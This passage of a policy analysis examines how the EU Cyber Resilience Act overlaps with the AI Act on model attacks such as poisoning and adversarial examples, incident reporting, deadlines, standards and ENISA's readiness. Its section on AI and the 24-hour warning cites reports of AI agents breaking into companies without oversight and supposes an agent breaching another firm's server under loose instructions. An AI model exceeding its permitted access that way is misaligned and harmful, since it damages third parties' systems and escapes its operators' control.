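The CRA's requirements cover many attacks on AI. Part I of Annex I requires manufacturers to protect data, programs and settings against unauthorised changes, which covers poisoning if someone breaks into the training data or swaps a model file. It also requires them to protect confidential data and limit the attack surface. Manufacturers must check components they obtain from others, including pre-trained models, and must test and update the product throughout its support period. They can add new attacks to their risk assessments as researchers discover them, whereas a list of attacks written into the law would soon be out of date.

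However, Annex I of the CRA doesn't mention attacks on models. Recital 51 does, but a recital guides interpretation and does not create a duty by itself. The CRA also treats a vulnerability mainly as a flaw that a manufacturer can find, fix and disclose, whereas an adversarial example often exploits the way a model generalises from its training data. Retraining the model against one set of deceptive inputs may leave it open to others. A manufacturer could patch its software very well and keep a complete inventory of it while knowing little about how easily someone can fool the model.

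A product that meets a harmonised CRA standard is presumed to conform with the CRA requirements that the standard covers, but not with Article 15 of the AI Act. The European Commission's request for AI Act standards covers cybersecurity separately, which suggests the Commission did not expect general product standards to be enough. In June 2026, it was still preparing a request for further CRA standards for ordinary products such as recruitment software.

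Deemed compliance is legally no wider than Article 15, because the third condition requires Article 15's level of protection. The evidence is the weak point, because a declaration of conformity is a short statement by the manufacturer, and for self-assessed products no outsider has to examine the supporting tests before sale. But the recruitment company would also assess itself if it complied with Article 15 directly, so Article 12 doesn't remove an independent check.

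The exception for important products raises a more serious doubt. Before an AI Act notified body can assess the CRA's requirements, authorities have to verify that it meets the CRA's criteria. Article 12 does not require them to check a CRA notified body against the AI Act's criteria in the same way. For the case in the middle row of the table, a CRA notified body might be expert in access control hardware but have no experience of attacks on face recognition models. Its approval would cover Annex I, but the claim about Article 15 would still depend largely on the manufacturer's own assurance.

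### One event, two reports

Article 12 keeps the two laws' reporting duties separate. The CRA report concerns an attack on a product's security, while the AI Act report concerns harm that an AI system has caused. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The AI Act column below follows the European Commission's *Article 73*.

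| | CRA, Article 14 | AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Actively exploited vulnerability or severe incident | Serious incident linked to a high-risk AI system |
| Recipient | Coordinating CSIRT and ENISA, through the single reporting platform | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred, or in some cases the Commission's AI Office |
| Deadline | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | As soon as the provider establishes a likely causal link, and at most 15 days after awareness |
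| Shorter deadline | None | 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

One event can require both reports. If an attacker exploits a flaw in the recruitment software and changes the model so that it rejects older applicants, the company must file a CRA early warning. Unlawful age discrimination could also be a serious incident under the AI Act, in which case the company would have to report it to the authority in each country where it happened. The company would file only the CRA report if the attacker just stole source code, and only the AI Act report if the model discriminated without any attack.

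If the provider built the recruitment software on its own general-purpose AI model, it reports to the AI Office. For medical devices, the AI Act report covers only breaches of fundamental rights. Article 73 sets the same limit for providers of Annex III systems that already have equivalent reporting obligations under other EU laws. The CRA's obligations are unlikely to count as equivalent, because they cover exploited vulnerabilities whether or not anyone is harmed, and they don't cover harm that happens without an attack on the product.

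It is less clear when an attack on a model triggers the CRA's reporting duty. The CRA defines a vulnerability to include a "susceptibility" that a cyber threat can exploit, which could cover a face recognition model's weakness to people who fool it with printed glasses. On that reading, the manufacturer would have 24 hours to report the first reliable evidence that someone had done so, even if it had no fix.

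The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 of the AI Act on 26 September 2025, almost two months after the Act's deadline for the final version. The draft includes a reporting template and a discussion of overlaps with other laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that, under the draft, providers should use the business location of the deployer (the organisation using the system) if nobody knows where an incident occurred.

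### When the two laws start to apply

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III and a year later for AI in regulated products. The AI omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed both dates.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act requirements for Annex III uses, such as recruitment and biometrics |
| 11 December 2027 | The CRA's main requirements, including Article 12 |
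| 2 August 2028 | AI Act requirements for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the delay does not cover obligations outside Chapter III. Article 73 is outside that chapter, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed. The natural reading is that no provider has to report under Article 73 before December 2027.

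For Annex III systems, the AI Act starts to apply nine days before the CRA. A company that launches new recruitment software on 3 December 2027 must comply with Article 15 of the AI Act, but Hannes Snellman's *Art. 12 CRA* confirms that Article 12 of the CRA does not yet apply on that date. Article 42(3) of the AI Act contains a copy of the Article 12 rule, which the omnibus did not postpone. Relying on that copy would still require a declaration of conformity under the CRA, whose provisions on declarations start only on 11 December. It is safer to document compliance with Article 15 directly. The company can also avoid the gap by choosing another launch date.

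The transition rules for older designs could cause trouble for longer. Under the AI omnibus, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the AI Act's new requirements apply can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. The CRA's transition rules don't exempt existing types in this way, and EU product law generally treats each unit of hardware as reaching the market separately. A manufacturer of face recognition gates could therefore have to make units sold in 2028 comply with the CRA while the AI Act still exempts their design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply with the AI Act by 2 August 2030 in any case.

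A regulated product that contains AI and falls under both laws must meet the CRA first, almost eight months before the AI Act. If the manufacturer covers attacks on the AI model in its first CRA risk assessment, it can reuse that work for the AI Act in August 2028.

### The Commission's guidance and ENISA's part

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission to clarify AI Act interplay with cyber rules*, reported that the Commission had set up a joint work stream on these overlaps between the CRA expert group and national authorities from the European AI Board, the AI Act's coordination body, with a first meeting on 26 November 2025. The participants first asked about scope, definitions, overlapping security duties, conformity assessment and reporting, according to Bertuzzi's *EU AI, cyber resilience parties compile initial list of questions* (2025).

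At a second joint meeting on 20 May 2026, the Commission presented draft questions and answers, and participants could comment until 3 June. It told the expert group that month that it tentatively aimed to adopt them by the end of 2026, and that FAQs and guidance documents in principle carry equal authority. There was no sign of a published version by early December. The general CRA guidance of July 2026 does not list the AI Act among its main topics. The Commission must also publish guidelines by August 2027 on combining the AI Act with the product laws in its Annex I, but the CRA is not one of them.

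ENISA has no decision-making role here, and Article 12 of the CRA gives it no task. It does not review declarations of conformity, authorise notified bodies or receive reports under Article 73 of the AI Act. It gives national authorities technical advice under the CRA and has a permanent seat on the AI Act's advisory forum, which advises the Commission and the AI Board. Recital 78 of the AI Act encourages the Commission to cooperate with ENISA on the cybersecurity of AI systems.

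ENISA could gain more influence through certification. Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a high-risk system with a European cybersecurity certificate is presumed to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. ENISA drafts the certification schemes at the Commission's request, so a scheme that tested models against poisoning and evasion could supply some of the evidence that a CRA declaration may lack. The European Commission's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2026, gives ENISA a different role, which is to help the Commission develop a blueprint for secure access to advanced AI systems for cybersecurity purposes.

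## What has Lepassaar said about readiness, and does the record bear it out?

Lepassaar has said little in public about whether Europe is ready for the CRA. His statements from 2026 are mostly about ENISA's own role, especially the reporting platform. He does not claim in any of them that manufacturers, standards bodies or testing laboratories are ready.

### His statements

In January 2026 ENISA (2026) published its work programme for 2026 to 2028, with a foreword by Lepassaar. He wrote that the reporting platform would open in September and called it "a global first for vulnerability management". He also promised that ENISA would help member states implement the CRA, and he welcomed the Digital Omnibus and a proposed revision of the Cybersecurity Act. He said he was "confident" that the planned work would help the agency reach its goals.

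Lepassaar's June foreword to ENISA's *2025 Consolidated Annual Activity Report* (2026) does not mention the CRA. The closest topic it covers is the European Vulnerability Database, which he called "an essential tool". The omission may not mean much because the foreword looks back on 2025, but the Management Board's assessment in the same report mentions the CRA several times.

When the platform opened in September, Markovic quoted Lepassaar as saying that streamlined reporting "helps to build a more resilient Digital Single Market". On 1 October a news site summarised Lepassaar's remarks about AI to the Estonian broadcaster ERR, which are discussed below.

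Lepassaar does not appear to have said anything in public about how the CRA and the AI Act fit together.

Lepassaar was right about the launch date, although the platform opened without several planned functions. His claim that it is "a global first" is harder to accept, because China's 2021 rules on vulnerabilities in network products already require companies to report flaws to a government platform within two days. The EU's platform may still be the first shared by authorities in many countries, which is perhaps what he meant. His September remark about resilience expressed a hope, since the platform had only just opened.

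### ENISA's staff and money

ENISA had little spare money or staff capacity when it was building the platform. It committed €26.7 million in 2025, or 99.96% of its budget, and filled 98% of the posts in its staffing plan, according to its annual report. It recruited 21 people, but staff turnover rose from 4.49% to 6.42%, and the Management Board told the agency to bring it below 5%.

These totals cover the whole agency and do not show how much goes to the CRA tasks. If ENISA spent the platform tender's full €11 million evenly over four years, it would spend €2.75 million a year, about a tenth of its 2025 budget, though the money need not all come from that budget.

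ENISA also took on other work in 2025. It signed agreements with the Commission's digital department worth €28.1 million, more than its own budget for the year. It also agreed to run the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of private companies that help respond to serious incidents. Extra money pays for contractors and services, but the agency's own staff still have to manage them.

The Management Board praised ENISA's preparations for the platform and its support for the CRA. It also called on the agency to step up work on its CRA tasks, "notably on open-source software", and to prioritise a plan for improving its own cybersecurity, because of its new responsibilities. The plan matters because ENISA now holds early warnings about unpatched flaws. The Board identified no critical weaknesses in ENISA's internal controls in 2025, and its request for a plan does not mean it found the platform insecure.

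The revision of the Cybersecurity Act, which sets ENISA's mandate, could change the agency's position. Lepassaar welcomed the revision in January, but the European Commission still described it as a proposal in June, three months before the platform opened. ENISA therefore had to prepare for the launch under its existing mandate.

### What small manufacturers told ENISA

The best evidence on manufacturers comes from ENISA's *SME CRA Survey Report* (2026). In February and March 2026 the agency asked companies with fewer than 250 employees what they knew about the CRA, what security practices they had and what help they wanted. It also asked 17 questions about how mature their processes were, on a scale from 1 (no process) to 5 (a process that the company measures and keeps improving).

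ENISA received 194 responses: 72 from medium-sized companies, 69 from small ones and 53 from microcompanies, which have fewer than ten employees. Software developers were the largest group, at 41%. Participation was voluntary, and ENISA warns that the sample does not represent all small European firms. Firms that answer a survey about the CRA have probably heard more about it than other firms, whose awareness and readiness may well be lower.

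Two thirds of respondents (66%) had heard of the CRA before the survey, or 74% if the 20 organisations that gave no answer are excluded, leaving 174. But only 14% rated their understanding of conformity assessment as good or very good, and 13% said the same about the required documentation. One in five did not know whether the CRA applied to them.

Their practices were further behind. Only 35% used software bills of materials, which the CRA will require, and 24% used threat modelling, a structured way of identifying how someone might attack a product. ENISA treats threat modelling as a CRA requirement too, though strictly the CRA requires a risk assessment, and threat modelling is one way to do it. Just 11% expected no difficulty in building security into their products from the start.

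The results on incident response matter most for the reporting duty. Incident response and managing products over their lifetime were the weakest areas, with an average score of 2.6 out of 5. More than a third of microcompanies (36%) had no incident response plan, and 57% had nobody responsible for cybersecurity, inside or outside the company. A firm without either could easily miss the 24-hour deadline, or fail to notice that anyone had exploited its product. Small firms are exempt from fines for sending the early warning late, which protects them from some of the consequences but does not get the warning to the CSIRT any sooner.

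The survey took place about six months before the reporting duty began, so some of these firms may have improved since. It also leaves out large manufacturers, which sell many of the most widely used products and usually have security teams. It is good evidence that many small firms had a lot to do in early 2026, but weak evidence of how ready the whole market was on 11 September.

Respondents mainly wanted practical help, including templates for technical documentation (73%), technical tools for assessing compliance (68%) and step-by-step guidance on documentation (66%). The same share that chose templates (73%) chose financial support, which ENISA's advisories and playbooks cannot provide. ENISA suggested a simple incident response template that would explain when and how to use the reporting platform.

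### Standards and notified bodies

Manufacturers need harmonised standards to show that they comply with the CRA without making their own case for each requirement. In February 2025, the Commission asked the three European standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, to develop them. The first appeared on 18 November 2026, with more than 30 others in preparation, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. That first standard sets out general principles for managing a product's security from design to the end of its life.

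The Commission calls the publication a signal that the standards framework is "becoming operational". It is a step forward, but its legal value may be small. IBF Solutions' *Current status of standardisation for the Cyber Resilience Act*, an article by a company that sells compliance software, reports that there are no plans to cite this standard in the EU's Official Journal. Without that citation, following the standard does not give a manufacturer a presumption of conformity.

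The table gives the original deadlines and the position in mid-November, as IBF Solutions describes them, with the publication date from the Commission.

| Standard | Original deadline | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General principles (EN 40000-1-2) | 30 August 2026 | Published on 18 November; no plan for citation |
| Vulnerability handling (EN 40000-1-3) | 30 August 2026 | Still a draft; citation likely |
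| Standards for particular products | 30 October 2026 | Deadline now three months later, at the end of January 2027 |
| Technical security measures | 30 October 2027 | In development |

On 10 November the Commission extended the deadlines for all the product-specific standards and some of the general ones. The standard on technical measures (bottom row) has the tightest timetable. It is supposed to help manufacturers meet the requirements in Annex I, but even on the original timetable they would get it only six weeks before those requirements apply. If the extension covers this standard too, it could arrive after the requirements take effect.

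Product-specific standards are further along. Poireault (2026) reported in *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* that ETSI had started the approval process for 17 of them in August. They cover products such as browsers, password managers, operating systems and routers. Manufacturers can already use the drafts to plan, though the final text may differ.

Delays to the standards also increase demand for notified bodies, which are only starting to get authorised. Without harmonised standards, the maker of a password manager, for example, cannot assess its own product and has to use one of these bodies.

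Member states need enough applicants to meet the end-of-2026 deadline. About 300 representatives of testing and certification bodies attended an event on the CRA in April, according to the European Commission's minutes of the June expert group meeting, so there is no lack of interest. But attendance is a poor guide to how many bodies will pass accreditation or how many products each can handle. The Commission was still suggesting ways for authorities to accredit bodies where no standards were available.

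Participants at that meeting expected most requests to be for Module B, the procedure in which a notified body examines a product's design and a specimen of it. They also warned that manufacturers of ordinary products might voluntarily ask for an outside assessment, which would lengthen the queue for manufacturers that are required to get one. A shortage could keep some important products off the market in December 2027, but it would not affect the current reporting duty.

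### AI and the 24-hour warning

In remarks to ERR, Lepassaar responded to recent reports of AI systems breaking into companies, apparently without human oversight, and to warnings at the United Nations that AI could escape human control. He rejected that description of AI agents, according to Daily Baltic's *EU cybersecurity chief says AI exploits freedom humans give it* (2026), an English summary that does not quote him directly. He said that people set the agents' goals and limits, and that problems arise when people give them too much freedom, design them badly or fail to consider what their tools can do.

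This account helps explain who is responsible, but it doesn't establish how dangerous agents are. An agent that breaks into a system because its instructions were too loose does the same damage whether or not it "escaped" anyone's control.

His account also raises a question about the CRA that he did not discuss. A manufacturer must report an exploited vulnerability only if a malicious actor exploited it. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to collect some data, and the agent breaks into another firm's server through a flaw in the server's software. If the agent is just a program and the person who instructed it meant no harm, it is not obvious that there was a malicious actor. The software's manufacturer might still have to report the break-in as a severe incident, because the definition of a severe incident depends on the effect on the product's security. The Commission could usefully clarify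 this.

Lepassaar also said that AI models can be very effective at finding vulnerabilities and are fairly good at exploiting them, while fixing them often takes longer and needs more human involvement. This observation bears more directly on ENISA's work.

ENISA is studying such models itself. On 10 September, the day before the platform opened, a Commission spokesman confirmed that the agency had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Anthropic had released the model only to a limited number of approved partners because of concerns about its hacking abilities. ENISA had earlier received access to OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. The spokesman gave no results, so the announcement shows that ENISA can examine these models but not what it has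 learned from them.

In its threat report for 2025, ENISA (2026) had already described exploited vulnerabilities as a common way for intruders to gain access, with a share of 60.4%. It also found that criminals and state-linked groups were continuing to build AI into their operations. By November, the agency was warning that AI was "industrialising" cyberattacks and shortening the time attackers need to exploit a flaw, according to Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks and shrinking the time for exploitation* (2026).

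Finding flaws faster does not by itself increase the number of mandatory reports. If a manufacturer uses AI to find 500 flaws in its product and fixes them before anyone exploits them, it has nothing to report. The workload grows when attackers find and exploit flaws faster, because manufacturers and CSIRTs still file and forward each report by hand. A manufacturer with ten exploited flaws would have to file up to thirty reports.

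The 24-hour limit also covers only part of the delay. If attackers start exploiting a flaw on Monday and the manufacturer finds out on Friday, an early warning sent on Saturday can still meet the deadline, five days after the attacks began. If AI lets attackers reach thousands of systems within hours, a report sent on time may come too late for many victims. It can still help those the attackers have not reached, and it shows authorities in other countries what to look for.

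The slow repair that Lepassaar described could cause the more serious problem. Article 14 sets no deadline for fixing a flaw, and Annex I's duty to fix flaws without delay does not apply yet. If attackers exploit flaws faster but manufacturers don't fix them faster, ENISA and the CSIRTs will hold information about more unpatched flaws for longer. Security experts warned about this concentration of risk in 2023.

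AI may also narrow the gap by helping organisations find and deal with vulnerabilities faster. The European Commission's action plan of July 2026 encourages them to use AI, including open-source models, for this purpose. The law firm Freshfields (2026) thinks companies may have to change which problems they fix first. ENISA could also reduce the strain without a change in the law by providing an API and forwarding reports faster. So far there is no public evidence that the volume of reports has overwhelmed the platform or the CSIRTs.

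### Is the regime unworkable or out of date?

Industry objects that the deadlines are too short, which is the opposite of the worry about AI. In *Digital simplification package Cyber* (2025), the trade association DIGITALEUROPE asked the EU to drop "premature early warnings" and give companies 72 hours, as under the GDPR, to assess an incident properly before reporting it. It also wanted one reporting template and one threshold for significant incidents across the different laws.

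A common template makes sense, because a company under attack gains nothing from describing the same event several times. The case for waiting 72 hours is weaker, because the early warning is short. Removing it would save staff some work on the first day of a crisis, when they are busiest, but other countries could learn of an attack two days later, and attackers are getting faster.

Anthony Rutkowski attacks the CRA more broadly in *The EU Cyber Resilience Act Regime*, published in CircleID in July 2026. He argues that researchers had described the basic limits of computer security by 1970 and that those limits have not changed. He says governments and companies have since launched many schemes that ignored them, and that most failed. He sees the CRA as combining several of these failures, with unworkable mandates, too wide a jurisdiction and assumptions that AI has made outdated. He would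 replace it with a simpler law that uses AI, relies on existing standards and focuses on practical enforcement.

The record supports part of this. The EU set the compliance deadline before the standards existed, the standards are late, and many small firms did not understand what they would have to prove. If AI tools find flaws faster than a small company can fix them, more paperwork about its repair process will not help it much.

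But the CRA bans only *known* exploitable vulnerabilities when a product ships, so it does not assume that products can be free of flaws. Manufacturers can use AI to meet its requirements, and the standards bodies can revise technical details without a new law. IBF Solutions traces much of those bodies' work to IEC 62443, an established family of standards for industrial systems, and to the EN 18031 standards for radio equipment. However, IEC 62443 itself will probably not give a presumption of conformity, so a manufacturer that already follows it still has to check its product against the new standards.

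On jurisdiction, defenders can point out that the EU is not acting entirely alone. According to the European Commission's minutes, eleven states in Europe and the Indo-Pacific are working on a common understanding of product security requirements. The initiative is voluntary and does not yet mean that countries accept each other's approvals.

The reporting duty has also had a milder reception than the criticism suggests. Days after the launch, Bressers introduced his podcast guest Daniel Thompson as explaining that the new duty is "not too bad". Bressers described it as "very approachable", with plenty more requirements to come. The duty is the easiest part of the CRA to comply with, since a firm whose products nobody attacks may never have to file anything. These two practitioners' early impressions are little evidence of readiness for conformity assessment, where small firms told ENISA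 they were least prepared.

AI may put the most strain on the CRA's ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities. A manufacturer that scans its product thoroughly before release will know about more flaws than a competitor that barely looks, and will have to fix every exploitable one before it can sell the product. The CRA counters this incentive to look less by requiring regular testing and a documented risk assessment. Whether that is enough will depend on how closely market surveillance authorities check the testing, especially for the ordinary products that manufacturers assess themselves.
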